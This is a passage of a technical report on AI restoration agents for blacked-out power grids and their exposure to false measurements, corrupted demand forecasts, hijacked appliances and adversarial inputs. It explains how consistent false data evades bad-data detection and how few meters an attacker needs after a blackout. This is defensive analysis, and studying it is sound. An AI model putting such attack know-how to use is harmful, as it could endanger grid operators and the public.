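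In the simulation, the framework has the correct layout of the damaged grid, every approved repair succeeds, and every repaired sensor reads correctly. The layout matters most, because a sensor at B covers C only through a calculation that uses the voltage at B and the current in the line between them. If the storm has cut that line and the records still show it intact, the program will count C as observable when it isn't.

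### When the recorded network is wrong

The same kind of error can make a switching step dangerous. Suppose a long line produces 60 megavars of reactive power when energized, and the island's only generator can absorb 80. The agent's records show an open breaker at the far end of the line, so the step looks safe. If the breaker is actually closed, the step also energizes a second line of the same length. Together the lines produce 120 megavars, and the voltage rises until a relay disconnects the line or the generator.

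A crew can prevent this by looking at the breaker before the agent energizes the line. Several utilities in the FERC study also compare field readings with earlier simulation results. An agent could do the same after each step and stop if the voltage is far from the predicted value. The difference would show that the next calculation may also be wrong, though it wouldn't identify which record is wrong.

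Records can also go out of date during the restoration. Some lines tripped repeatedly while Spain and Portugal were recovering, according to Power Peak Digest. An agent that marks a line as available after closing its breaker needs to keep checking that the line is live.

Small solar installations are harder to track. After the Iberian blackout, ENTSO-E's investigators had to estimate how much generation Spain lost from units smaller than one megawatt. Their evidence included reports from a single inverter company.

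This missing information affects how much load an agent can safely reconnect at once. Suppose that just before a blackout, a feeder drew 4 MW from the grid and its rooftop solar supplied another 3 MW, so customers were using 7 MW. When power returns, the solar inverters wait several minutes before they start, so the grid must supply the full load. With the average surge that Hachmann and colleagues measured, demand at reconnection would be 7 × 1.63 = 11.4 MW. An agent with only the 4 MW reading would predict 6.5 MW.

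### Little inertia and little reserve

A mistake of that size, about 5 MW, would hardly matter in normal operation. In a grid with 30,000 MVA of rotating machines and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the frequency would initially fall by about 0.001 Hz per second. In a 20 MVA island with the same inertia constant, it would initially fall by about 1.5 Hz per second and could reach 49 Hz in less than a second. SCADA typically collects readings every few seconds, so an agent might not see the fall until relays had disconnected customers. The agent therefore can't rely on correcting a bad step afterwards, and has to make sure there is enough spare generation before it acts.

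An island can have enough spare generation in total and still be unable to pick up a block of load safely. One generator in each island usually holds the frequency steady by taking up every change in demand. If the island has 30 MW to spare but only 5 MW of it is on that generator, connecting a 12 MW block would push the generator to its limit and the frequency would fall. The operator first has to raise the output of the other generators so that this one can reduce its own.

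Most utilities in the FERC study would track these limits in spreadsheets if they lost SCADA, using figures collected by phone. They also plan for the sudden loss of a running generator. An agent needs the same information for each island separately, because spare generation in one can't supply another until operators connect them.

### Conditions outside the training data

A policy trained on a working grid may have learned relationships that no longer hold during recovery. Closing an extra line on a heavily loaded grid usually reduces the load on the others. In a newly started island, the same action adds reactive power that the generators may be unable to absorb. The policy will still produce an answer, because a neural network gives an output for any set of numbers, and that answer may look as certain as usual.

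Missing data can cause the same kind of error. Suppose the software fills each missing voltage with zero. During training, zero always meant that a line was dead, so the policy may treat a live line as dead because its sensor has lost power. Keeping the last reading instead can make a dead line look live. Designers can add a separate input for "unknown", but they also have to train the policy on many cases in which large parts of the grid are unknown. Jun Li's policy assumed access to every voltage and flow, so it was not trained on such cases.

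There have been too few blackouts to prepare an agent for every kind of failure. The April 2025 blackout was the first recorded in continental Europe in which rising voltage and generator disconnections reinforced each other, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. An agent trained on every earlier blackout in that grid would have had no example of this pattern.

Simulations can supply more examples, but the simulated equipment has to behave like the real thing. The same investigation found that many Spanish generators had protection settings that differed from the requirements or didn't suit the needs of the grid. A simulator that modeled every generator as following the rules could have shown some staying connected when the real ones would have shut down. Correcting the simulator takes data from the plant owners, which even the official investigators had trouble getting. ECO News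 reports that a lack of cooperation from entities in Spain limited the investigators' conclusions.

Published tests do little to measure this weakness. Chowdhury and Li, for example, trained and tested their Q-network on different outages from the same simulated collection, which shows how well it handles new outages of a familiar kind. A harder test would change the kind of outage between training and testing, for instance from nearly all sensors working to half of them gone.

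Human operators face unfamiliar conditions too, and few have ever carried out a real black start. But a confused operator can stop and call a colleague, whereas an agent needs a rule for when to stop. The rule might apply when more measurements are missing than in any training case, or when two steps in a row produce voltages far from the predicted ones. Setting these limits is difficult. If they were too strict, operators would have to do most of the restoration themselves, and if they were too loose, the agent would continue after its model had failed.

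### When an intruder may still be inside

In the first hours after a blackout, operators may not know whether a fault or an attack caused it. Chile's grid coordinator, Coordinador Eléctrico Nacional (2025), traced that country's blackout to a control and communications scheme for relays protecting both circuits of a 500-kilovolt line. Engineers can reach such a conclusion by examining the equipment afterwards, but operators need to restore the grid before then, so they have to decide which devices to use without knowing the cause.

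If an attack caused the blackout, a device that responds normally may be more dangerous than one that has stopped responding. An agent can mark a missing reading as unknown, but it has no obvious reason to question a plausible one. An intruder who controls a substation's communications could report a closed breaker as open, creating the overvoltage problem described above. Attackers can also avoid statistical detection by choosing false readings that agree with one another.

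A second source of data helps only if the intruder can't change both sources. A crew member can read a meter on site and report the value by phone, and plant staff can check the frequency on their own instruments. Most utilities in the FERC study also receive phasor measurements through a system separate from SCADA, though they use these measurements mainly to analyze disturbances afterwards. Comparing two SCADA screens wouldn't help an agent, since both could show the same false value.

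The intruder could also cause a second blackout. If utilities in the study weren't sure they had removed the cause of the first blackout, they might keep their islands separate for longer, so that another attack would affect a smaller area. If the generator holding an island's frequency had compromised controls, they would switch to another generator or rebuild from another island.

However, keeping islands separate makes each one weaker. Suppose two 100 MVA islands both have an inertia constant of 4 seconds, and one loses a generator supplying 5 MW. That island's frequency initially falls by 0.31 Hz per second. If operators had already joined the islands, the frequency would fall half as fast, and both islands' spare generation could help stop it. The right choice depends on how likely another attack is, which operators can't determine from electrical measurements. An agent scored on how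 quickly it restores demand will tend to join the islands as soon as their voltages and frequencies match, unless its designers or operators give it a reason to wait.

The National Academies warn that investigators might treat systems affected by a cyberattack as evidence, which could delay repairs by utility crews. Meanwhile, the utility's IT staff would be trying to restore SCADA. An agent would need a current list of the systems the staff had checked. If it resumed sending commands through a system that was responding but hadn't been checked, it could give the intruder another way to control the grid.

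### How hard it is to keep a large area dark

The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The scenario amounts to 16.8 billion person-hours without power. Dividing by 10,000 gives about 1.7 million person-hours, equivalent to 280,000 people losing power for six hours.

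An attacker could try to reach the larger figure by physically damaging critical equipment, or by causing a cascading blackout and then preventing recovery. GovAI found no single technical obstacle to either. The main difficulty is coordinating people with different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. The most capable states may already be able to do this, but the risk of retaliation discourages them from trying it outside a war. Attacks causing $10 billion in damage appear considerably easier.

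In most restorations, a local setback, such as a second collapse in one island, is a more realistic concern than a week-long national blackout. Delegation could change that if many utilities let the same agent operate switches. An attacker who compromised the agent's supplier might then reach many control rooms through one operation, although crews could still disconnect the agent and operate the switches by hand.

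## How can false measurements lead an agent to the wrong action?

A restoration agent chooses each step based on field readings. Control room software catches many faulty readings by checking whether they are consistent with one another. An attacker can get past that check by changing several readings so that they remain consistent, a technique called false data injection. A blackout makes this easier because many of the meters whose readings would have conflicted with the false values stop reporting.

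### How a control room detects a bad reading

State-estimation software normally works with more measurements than it strictly needs. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the usual simplified version, which relates the readings to the state of the grid by

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of m meter readings, x the list of n unknown quantities, and e the measurement errors. The unknowns in this version are the voltage angles at the buses. H is a table of numbers that gives the reading each meter should show for any state x. It depends on which lines are connected and how strongly each one opposes current.

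The software then calculates the state that fits all the readings best:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W contains a weight for each meter, equal to one divided by the variance of its error, so a meter whose typical error is half that of another gets four times the weight. Engineers call this method weighted least squares.

The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the actual readings and those the estimated state would produce. Bad-data detection adds up the squared residuals and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. Engineers set the threshold based on the false-alarm rate they will accept. After an alarm, many programs remove the reading with the largest residual relative to its expected error, then repeat the calculation until the test passes.

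Suppose two equally accurate meters measure the same flow of 10 MW. The flow is the only unknown, so the estimate is the average of the two readings. If someone changes one reading to 7 MW, the estimate becomes 8.5 MW and the residuals are 1.5 and −1.5 MW. With a typical meter error of 0.5 MW, the weighted sum of squares is 2 × (1.5/0.5)² = 18. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is 6.6, so the software raises an alarm. If someone changes both readings to 7 MW, the estimate is 7 MW and both residuals are zero, so the software raises no alarm.

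| Readings (true flow 10 MW) | Estimate | Residuals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 7 | 8.5 | 1.5, −1.5 | Alarm, but either meter could be the wrong one |
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 0, 0 | No alarm |
| 10, 10 and 7 | 9 | 1, 1, −2 | Alarm, and the software removes the false reading |
| 10, 7 and 7 | 8 | 2, −1, −1 | Alarm, and the software removes the true reading |
| 7 only | 7 | 0 | No alarm |

In the fourth row, the two false readings outweigh the true one. Engineers knew about errors that agree with each other long before anyone studied them as an attack, and they developed more elaborate methods for finding the bad readings. But Liu and colleagues point out that those methods also use the residual to detect whether there are any bad readings, so they don't start if the residual is small.

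### Why consistent false data passes the test

The second row of the table is a simple case of a general result. Suppose an attacker adds a list of changes, a, to the true readings. If a = Hc for some list of numbers c, the new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The estimate moves by c, but the residual does not change. If the true readings would have passed the test, the false ones pass too, however strict the threshold. The residual stays the same because Hc is the change the meters would show if the grid had really moved from x to x + c, so the false readings fit a possible state of the grid.

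Liu and colleagues also prove that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find an undetectable change to the readings, whichever meters they are. Here m is the number of meters and n is the number of unknowns, so m − n is the number of spare measurements. With two meters and one unknown, there is one spare, so the attacker needs both meters. If the blackout has stopped one of them from reporting, there is no spare, and the check will accept any value from the other.

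The same arithmetic applies to a larger area. One with 30 meters and 20 unknowns has ten spare measurements, so an attacker who controls any 11 meters can always make an undetectable change. If the blackout stops eight of the 30 meters from reporting, only two spares remain and any three meters are enough. An attacker who can choose the meters may need far fewer than the number that guarantees success. In simulations of a 300-bus network with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues usually needed only ten to give one chosen voltage angle a false value. But an attacker who was limited to less than a tenth of the meters and couldn't choose which ones almost never succeeded.

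State estimation software can't produce an estimate for an area when too few meters still work to determine its state. Early in a restoration, it also doesn't work on the blacked-out part of the grid. An agent that then acts on raw SCADA values has no residuals (differences between measured and estimated values) to test, so a single false reading may be enough to mislead it. Losing measurements can also hinder the attacker, who may have controlled some of the failed meters, but an agent can't count on that.

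### How demanding such an attack is

The theorem assumes an attacker who knows H and can change the right readings, both of which are hard. H changes whenever equipment fails or goes out for maintenance, and normally only the control center has the current version. Many of the meters are in guarded substations, so the attacker has to get into the substations or alter the data before the estimation software uses it. Liu and colleagues concluded in 2011 that these attacks posed no immediate threat to real grids.

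Restoration can make these requirements harder or easier to meet. Every switching step changes H, so an outsider's copy soon goes out of date. However, a new island may contain only a few lines, so an attacker has less to learn, and an intruder still inside the control center can read the current H.

Real grids also follow nonlinear equations, z = h(x) + e, so a change that is invisible in the simplified version can leave a residual. The review *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) counts this as an advantage for operators. But an attacker who knows the nonlinear equations can still hide the change by sending the readings that h would give for the false state. In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (2010), Teixeira, Dán and Sandberg tested stealthy false data on working control-room software, using a network of 14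 substations and 27 buses. They warn that schemes that detect basic attacks may fail against an intelligent attacker.

A false estimate causes physical harm only if someone acts on it, and researchers disagree about how often that would happen. *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2021) lists possible consequences including a series of line outages and even a national blackout. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reached a much more reassuring result in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, using a simulated 2,000-bus model of Texas.

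Chu and colleagues tested attacks on a grid that followed the N-1 rule, which means it must stay within its limits after losing any one line or generator. They first used an attack that earlier researchers had designed with a simpler model of how operators schedule generation. The attack makes demand appear to shift between locations, so that the scheduling software sends more power over a chosen line. They aimed it at a transformer that carried about 77% of its rating at the hour of highest demand. The simpler model predicted an overload at every attack strength they tried, but the actual flow didn't change. The more realistic software had left enough spare capacity for a failure elsewhere that the false data didn't affect any of the limits constraining its schedule.

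Chu and colleagues then gave the attacker complete knowledge of the scheduling software. Even this attacker could overload a line only after physically disabling another part of the grid and gaining control of a large share of the measurements.

This is good evidence about an intact grid, but it applies poorly to one that operators are still rebuilding. A half-restored area may have only one line supplying it, so it can't meet the N-1 rule. Suppose that line carries 95% of its rating and false readings show 80%. An agent might reconnect a block of load that adds 15%, which would bring the real flow to 110% and could black out the whole area again. The simulation also covered only overloads caused by rescheduling generators, not switching mistakes, overvoltage or the joining of islands.

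Liu and colleagues add that people usually take part in control-room decisions, which lowers the risk because an experienced operator may notice that something looks wrong. There is no such protection when an agent acts alone.

### From a false value to a wrong switch

Before the software can estimate anything, a program called the topology processor has to work out which lines are connected. It does this from the reported positions of the circuit breakers and builds the network model that H represents. *False Analog Data Injection Attack Towards Topology Errors* (2018) explains that a wrong breaker position usually biases the estimate badly and can also make bad-data detection malfunction. In the method that the paper analyzes, when the true position of the breaker is unknown or an intruder controls it, an attacker can cause the same kind of error by falsifying flow and voltage readings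 instead of the breaker position.

A false breaker position should normally conflict with the power flow on the line. *One Breaker is Enough* (2015) finds that, in theory, one false position can go undetected in normal operation if the attacker also blocks certain flow readings. After a blackout, those readings may already be missing.

False data can hide a real line outage or make a working line appear to be out, according to *Local Cyber-Physical Attack for Masking Line Outage and Topology Attack* (2018). A fake outage makes the control center search for damage that doesn't exist and avoid sending power over a working line. During a restoration, this could lead an agent to reject its best route to a power plant.

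**A live line that appears dead.** Suppose an agent plans to energize a line from one island, and a false SCADA value shows the line as dead when it is already live from another island. Closing the breaker would join the two islands without synchronizing them first, at a random phase angle. Half the time, the angle would be more than 90 degrees, which puts at least 1.4 times the normal voltage across the breaker. The relay that normally blocks such a command would still block it, so the false value is dangerous mainly if someone has bypassed the relay or the breaker doesn't have one.

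If a closed breaker appears open, an agent can miscalculate line voltages and cause an overvoltage, as in the earlier example of two long lines. On a local feeder, the same error can send current into a fault. On the feeder with a tree on the middle of its three sections, for example, the switch between the first two sections may appear open when it is closed. When the agent closes the substation breaker to supply the first section, current also flows into the damaged wires, and a relay reopens the breaker. On a strong grid, customers wait a few more minutes for power, but in a small island, the fault may pull the voltage down far enough to disconnect the only generator.

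A false fault signal has a similar effect. FLISR locates a fault from sensors along the feeder, which *Survey on Methods for Detection, Classification and Location of Faults* (2025) calls fault passage indicators. Suppose each section has a sensor at its start. With the tree on the middle section, only the first two sensors should send a signal. If the third also sends one, the agent places the fault in the last section, isolates that section, and energizes the first two, including the damaged one.

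The software in *A Two-Stage Service Restoration Method for Electric Power Distribution Systems* (2020) also uses smart meters and customers' calls, which can correct the mistake. They work well for a single fault because meters on either side of it respond differently. After a regional blackout, every customer has lost power, so the meters and calls are little help in locating the damage on one feeder.

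False readings can also mislead neural networks that detect faults, possibly without shifting a state estimate. In *A Practical Adversarial Attack on Contingency Detection of Smart Energy Systems* (2021), Sabounchi and Wei-Kocsis changed voltage readings in a simulated nine-bus grid by at most 1% of normal voltage, which greatly reduced a neural network's ability to detect a physical attack on a generator. They tested only one event, in a grid that was running normally.

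To make a breaker connect two islands that only appear to be in phase, an attacker would have to falsify the local measurements used by the synchronizer at the breaker or change its settings. The synchronizer has to time the final command from those measurements because the phase angle between the islands changes too quickly for even accurate SCADA data to be used.

A false SCADA value can still do damage before that point. Suppose one island runs at 50.0 Hz and the other at 49.8 Hz, but a false reading adds 0.4 Hz to the second, so it appears to run at 50.2 Hz. The agent lowers that island's generation until the display shows 50.0 Hz. The real frequency is then 49.6 Hz, so the gap between the islands has doubled and the second is closer to the level at which relays disconnect customers. The synchronizer will not join them, and the agent cannot see why because its display shows both at 50.0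 Hz.

### False readings, wrong records and broken sensors

Bad information can come from an attacker, a failed sensor, or an old error in the utility's database. Each needs a different repair, so the utility has to correct a wrong record, replace a broken sensor, or stop using a communication channel that an intruder controls. But the agent often can't tell which problem it has. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, notes that an accidental change and a malicious one can look the same in the data.

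Ordinary sensor faults are usually the easiest to find, because a failed meter's reading rarely fits those of its neighbors. An exception can occur after a blackout, when a substation loses its communications and the control room keeps displaying the last readings from all of its meters. These readings were all true at the same moment, so they fit together. In the notation above, they differ from the current readings by about H(x_old − x_new), which has the same form as Hc, the kind of error an attacker would have to construct. If the layout of the area hasn't changed and every meter in it froze at the same time, the residual test won't detect the error. A time stamp on each reading would reveal the problem, provided that the agent checks it and the stamp comes from the meter.

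Errors in the grid's records are harder to find. In Xia's simulations of a 123-node feeder, bad-data tests caught large errors, such as a wrong switch position, but often missed smaller ones, such as a solar installation listed on the wrong phase, a wrong impedance for a side line, or a wrong setting for one inverter. The estimation software partly compensates for such errors by adjusting its rough estimates of customer demand.

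Even when a wrong record does cause an alarm, the software may misidentify the error. If H is wrong, an accurate meter can have the largest residual. An agent that automatically discards that meter's reading removes the evidence that its network model is wrong, and the test passes on the next attempt. It would be safer for the agent to leave that part of the grid alone until a crew has checked the equipment.

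### How exposed is telemetry from solar panels and batteries?

Local feeders have few meters, so their operators increasingly depend on data from distributed energy resources. These readings often reach the utility through an inverter manufacturer's cloud service or a company that manages many small installations, and the utility usually controls neither.

Xia's simulation shows how strongly such data can influence the estimate. The feeder had 26 solar installations that reported their power to within 1% of their rating. For customer demand, the software had only forecasts with a typical error of 30%, so weighted least squares relied heavily on the solar data. When a typical solar power reading changed, 99% of the change went into the estimate and only 1% appeared in the reading's residual, compared with half and half in the two-meter example.

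Xia then simulated an attacker who controlled all the solar data and knew both the operator's model and its measurements. The attacker hid an overvoltage that would follow if the operator let some solar installations export more power. In a typical case, the largest change to any reported voltage was 0.53%. The attack raised the total used in the bad-data test by 0.9, but the total would have had to rise by about 30 from its usual value to reach the test's threshold. A program that checked the agent's actions using the same estimate would have been wrong too.

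These results come from one feeder in normal operation, and the simulated attacker knew more than most real ones would. During a restoration, demand forecasts are probably even less reliable because of cold load pickup, which would give the solar data more influence. But the inverters are off when a feeder first comes back, so an agent could use a simple check and reject any report of solar output during that period as false.

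There is also evidence that attackers could reach this equipment. In March 2025, the security company Forescout (2025) disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in the products of three large inverter manufacturers, including their cloud services. Some could have let an attacker take control of inverters. The manufacturers have fixed all the reported vulnerabilities, but the disclosure shows that a utility can't assume this telemetry is trustworthy just because it comes from a major manufacturer's products. Forescout sells protection against such attacks, and its disclosure doesn't show that anyone has used solar data to deceive a grid operator.

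### Who has tested this during a restoration?

Almost all the experiments above used a grid in normal operation. Two studies from 2021 come closer to restoration. One covers false data attacks on the systems that synchronize microgrids, and the other covers such attacks on the software that utilities use to manage outages. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (2026), a paper on detecting small false changes, cites both. Recent reviews tend to treat false data and restoration separately. For example, *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) discusses false data in a chapter on threats and restoring power after blackouts in a chapter on energy storage.

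*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) corrupts data during restoration, but it falsifies demand forecasts, not live measurements. This report therefore has no figures for how often false measurements would make a restoration agent choose a harmful step, or for how much losing meters in a blackout would raise that rate. Engineering journals may contain other studies that corrupt data during restoration.

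Forecasting programs learn from the demand that substation meters record. A false measurement can therefore affect the forecast, and through it the restoration plan, even after the meter is accurate again.

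## How can a corrupted demand forecast break a restoration plan?

A feeder without power draws nothing, so its meters can't show how much demand will appear when a switch closes. A restoration agent has to rely on a forecast. An attacker who alters that forecast can put a wrong number into the plan without touching the grid's measurements.

### Why a plan needs a forecast

The last reading before the blackout is a poor substitute for a forecast. Suppose a residential feeder drew 1 MW when the grid failed at three in the morning, and the agent plans to reconnect it at eight, when those homes would normally use 3 MW. At that hour, cold load pickup adds a surge of 1.33 times normal demand, so the feeder draws 3 × 2.33 = 7.0 MW at reconnection. The surge also multiplies any forecast error. If the agent expects normal demand of 2.7 MW instead of 3 MW, it will underestimate the load at reconnection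 by 0.7 MW, not 0.3 MW.

Homes reconnected in the afternoon have a smaller surge in demand than those reconnected in the morning (1.03), but the surge takes about three times as long to die down. A restoration step delayed by a few hours may therefore need a longer pause after it.

Older planning methods represented this uncertainty with a surge formula and a range of possible demand. Newer ones often use neural networks that forecast demand from past demand, the time of day and the weather, which matters because heating and air conditioning make up much of the load. A utility measures its own demand, but it often buys weather data from an outside service, and those data may lack the cryptographic protection that would reveal tampering. In simulations of grids in normal operation, false public weather data have led operators to make costly generation decisions and disconnect customers unnecessarily.

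A blackout also makes the other inputs unreliable. If a forecasting model uses the previous 72 hours of demand, then after a ten-hour outage ten of those hours will show zero, a pattern the model may never have encountered in training. The utility would have to replace the zeros with estimates.

### Following a false forecast into the plan

In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang traced how a false forecast affects the grid. They trained two kinds of neural network on hourly demand and weather data for American homes and commercial buildings. Each forecast uses 72 hours of data, including 288 weather values (four per hour). Their simulated attacker changes only the few values to which the forecast is most sensitive. The attacker doesn't need to know how the network works inside, but must be able to query it and see its forecasts,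 so restricting access to the forecasting service is one defense.

The forecasts were most sensitive to a small number of inputs. Changing 100 weather values instead of ten never more than tripled the added forecast error. Commercial buildings were more exposed than homes. With ten altered values, one network's error increased about 22 times as much for a full-service restaurant as for low-consumption homes. A utility could use the same method to find its own most sensitive inputs and compare them with a second weather source before planning a restoration.

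The planning program then used the false forecasts at seven buses of the 123-bus test feeder, which it restored as four islands. A separate program ran each stage of the plan with the true demand to check whether any power flow satisfied all the limits. Three of the four islands failed at the second or third stage.

| Island and stage | Planned demand (kW) | True demand (kW) | Error (kW) | Covered by the grid-forming inverter (kW) | Result |
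|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island 1, stage 1 | 631 | 634 | 3 | 3 | Works |
| Island 4, stage 1 | 648 | 669 | 21 | 21 | Works |
| Island 4, stage 2 | 2,822 | 2,844 | 22 | 21 | Fails |
| Island 2, stage 3 | 3,004 | 3,013 | 9 | 0 | Fails |
| Island 3, stage 3 | 1,469 | 1,475 | 6 | 2 | Fails |

The errors that caused the failures were all below 1% of demand, while island 4 survived an error of about 3% at its first stage. Each island's one grid-forming inverter has to cover the whole error. At the first stage, only its capacity limits how much it can add, but from the second stage on, the limit on how much its output may change also applies.

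Island 4's grid-forming inverter had enough capacity, as it can supply 1,500 kW and was supplying about 659 kW when the second stage failed. It had covered 21 kW of the error at the first stage and was still covering that 21 kW at the second, so the island failed for lack of one more kilowatt.

The published outputs suggest why the plan had so little room for error. Between stages, the planned output of every grid-forming inverter changes by either 10.5 or 31.5 kW, up or down. This would follow if each of the three phases could change by at most 10.5 kW per stage and the plan used the full allowance on every phase. The program balances each phase separately, so unused allowance on one phase can't help another. If a phase is already rising as fast as the plan allows, any extra demand on it makes the stage infeasible.

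### How serious is the failure?

In this experiment, failure means that the program found no power flow within its limits. Chao and colleagues didn't simulate how frequency and voltage would change over time, so the result doesn't show that the islands would have collapsed. A real grid-forming inverter holds its voltage while its current changes with the load. It would normally supply the missing kilowatt at once, and the frequency would dip slightly further than the plan allowed.

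Nothing in the experiment corrects the plan as it runs, either. Someone watching island 4 would have seen demand 21 kW above the forecast at the first stage, and could have raised the setting of one grid-following inverter or delayed reconnecting a small block of customers. The study still counts 81% of the island's demand as unrestored, presumably because it treats all demand due from the second stage on as lost.

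The false forecast changed only the expected demand and the generator outputs based on it. The plan still closed switches and reconnected customers in the same order. A larger error might have led the program to a more dangerous sequence, but this experiment doesn't show one.

An error of 22 kW is also tiny compared with the ordinary uncertainty of restoration. If island 4's true demand of 2,844 kW included the average surge that Hachmann and colleagues measured, its normal demand would be about 1,745 kW. A change of one standard deviation in the surge (0.39 times normal demand) would then change the demand by about 680 kW, about 30 times the error that made the plan fail. A plan with so little margin would probably fail on many days without any attacker. The experiment does not show this because it assumes that the original forecast is accurate.

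An attacker has one advantage over ordinary error because they can push several forecasts in the same direction at once, while random errors at different buses partly cancel. It's hard to judge how noticeable the tampering would be, because the paper limits the change to each weather value but doesn't give the limit in degrees or any other unit.

The paper also has inconsistencies. For island 4, the text says supply and demand don't balance at buses 71, 92 and 99, but the table lists 75, 92 and 99. For island 3, the text first names buses 60 and 53, while the table lists 60 and 23, and bus 23 belongs to island 2. The unrestored share in island 3 is only 1.2%, although the customers due in its last stage account for at least a tenth of its demand. These problems make the exact locations and the severity scores unreliable, but they don't affect the basic explanation.

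If a restoration plan relies on one inverter to compensate for every deviation from the forecast and leaves it no room to adjust, even a small forecasting error can push the inverter past its limits. This claim is narrower than saying that a few false temperatures can black out a neighborhood, but it applies to any restoration agent that schedules generation from a forecast, including one that uses reinforcement learning.

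### Reserve, and what it costs

Chao and colleagues suggest having the grid-following inverters supply more of the power early on, so that the grid-forming ones keep room for later surprises, but they didn't test this. In their example, island 4 had more than 800 kW of spare capacity but couldn't use it quickly enough, so the suggestion would help only if the plan also left part of the allowed change unused. If the limit was 10.5 kW per phase, planning for a change of at most 8 kW would have left 2.5 kW on each phase. That is enough for the missing kilowatt in island 4, though perhaps not for the 9 kW in island 2.

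The other suggestion is chance-constrained planning, which needs an estimate of how forecast errors are distributed. Past forecasts can provide that estimate for ordinary errors but not for an attack, because an attacker can choose the error that does the most harm. Robust optimization doesn't need such an estimate.

Either way, customers wait longer. If an island can take on R megawatts at once, the surge is a, and the true normal demand could exceed the forecast by a fraction e, the largest block it can safely reconnect has a forecast demand of

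R / ((1 + a)(1 + e)).

With R = 5 MW and the average surge of 0.63, the largest block is 3.1 MW if the forecast is perfect and 2.6 MW if demand could be 20% higher than forecast. Restoring 30 MW of normal demand with the smaller blocks takes 12 blocks instead of 10. If operators wait half an hour between blocks, the last customers get power an hour later. This assumes that new generation restores the 5 MW margin before each block.

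Planners can reduce the harm from a corrupted forecast by reconnecting some customers later. *DERs-Aided Blackstart and Load Restoration Framework for Distribution Systems* (2024) simulates two islands that start at 8:45 and join at 10:00. The plan can delay customers who have their own switches to extend the network first and bring more solar installations online. The extra solar power increases the reserve only if the inverters can raise their output when demand exceeds the forecast.

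Updating the plan is a cheaper defense against a false forecast. *Model Predictive Black Start for Dynamic Formation of DER-Led Microgrids* (2025) applies model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and plans again from the new state of the grid. Another method uses measurements from blocks that already have power to update the forecasts for blocks that don't. If one block of homes draws 10% more than expected, the agent can raise its estimate for similar homes nearby. This doesn't protect the first block, and it works only if the new measurements are accurate.

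### When the attacker changes the demand itself

In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) studied a more direct way to upset a restart. They simulated an attacker who controls many internet-connected air conditioners and water heaters and switches them on together. The forecast may have been correct when the operator made it, but the attack then changes the demand.

The researchers tested this on a nine-bus model with 315 MW of demand, split into two islands running steadily at 60 Hz. After 30 seconds, demand jumped by the same amount at each of the three load buses, and 20 seconds later the islands were due to join. An extra 20 MW per bus pushed the frequency slightly below the usual limit, but the grid might still have recovered, because operators often allow wider limits during a black start. An extra 30 MW per bus destabilized the frequency when the islands joined, and the second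 island lost its generators even when they stayed separate. When the researchers changed how much power the generators' governors could add, the restart succeeded only with increases of up to 10 MW per bus.

The attack therefore had to add roughly 10% to 20% to demand, the equivalent of 30,000 to 60,000 air conditioners. The forecasting study counted an error of a fraction of a percent as failure. The two figures aren't directly comparable because one grid relied on rotating generators and the other on inverters. But the 2018 simulation did follow the frequency over time, and it shows that an island with responsive generators can survive errors much larger than a fraction of a percent.

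Soltan and colleagues describe several limits of their work. The compromised appliances all have to be in the area that operators are restoring. Air conditioners take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, so they may not cause a sudden enough jump in demand, although water heaters can. The simulations also don't fully include protective measures such as load shedding.

Restoration further complicates the attack. Appliances in a home without power can't respond to commands, and just after reconnection many of them, such as water heaters, are already running because of cold load pickup, so an attacker can't add demand by switching them on. The demand an attacker can add is probably smallest right after reconnection and grows as the surge dies down, which is also when operators are likely to think the island has settled.

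Later research has mostly examined grids in normal operation. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, by Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, models how protection equipment on a large North American grid reacts to such attacks and, as its title suggests, takes a more reassuring view. Protection is less reassuring during a restart, when load shedding cuts off customers whom operators have just reconnected. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* proposes generator settings that prevent lines from overloading after a sudden change in demand. These settings are useful on a working grid but don't address the low inertia of a new island.

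Researchers have also proposed defenses for conditions closer to those of a restart. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids under COVID-19 Low-Inertia Conditions* (2022) describes two defenses from earlier research, securing some of the appliances and using energy storage to offset the change in demand. *Predictive Energy Management for Mitigating Load Altering Attacks for Islanded Microgrids* (2025) uses batteries this way in small grids that run on their own. A battery can respond within a fraction of a second, but power that operators reserve in case of an attack can't supply customers.

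An agent still needs that reserve even if it updates the forecast. It can correct a false forecast once it measures the first block, but an attacker who controls appliances can wait until after the measurement to change the demand.

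## How easily are trained control policies misled?

False measurements and forecasts do harm by misrepresenting the grid. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can also switch to a harmful action even when its readings are only slightly wrong.

### Why a small change can flip an action

Many policies score every possible action and take the highest-scoring one. Suppose a policy receives 200 readings and scores closing switch A at 10.0 and closing switch B at 9.8. Changing any one reading by one unit moves the gap between the scores by 0.1. An attacker who shifts every reading by 0.02, each in the direction that favors B, moves the gap by 200 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.4, so the policy closes B. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel, typically moving the gap by only √200 × 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.03, and the policy would still close A.

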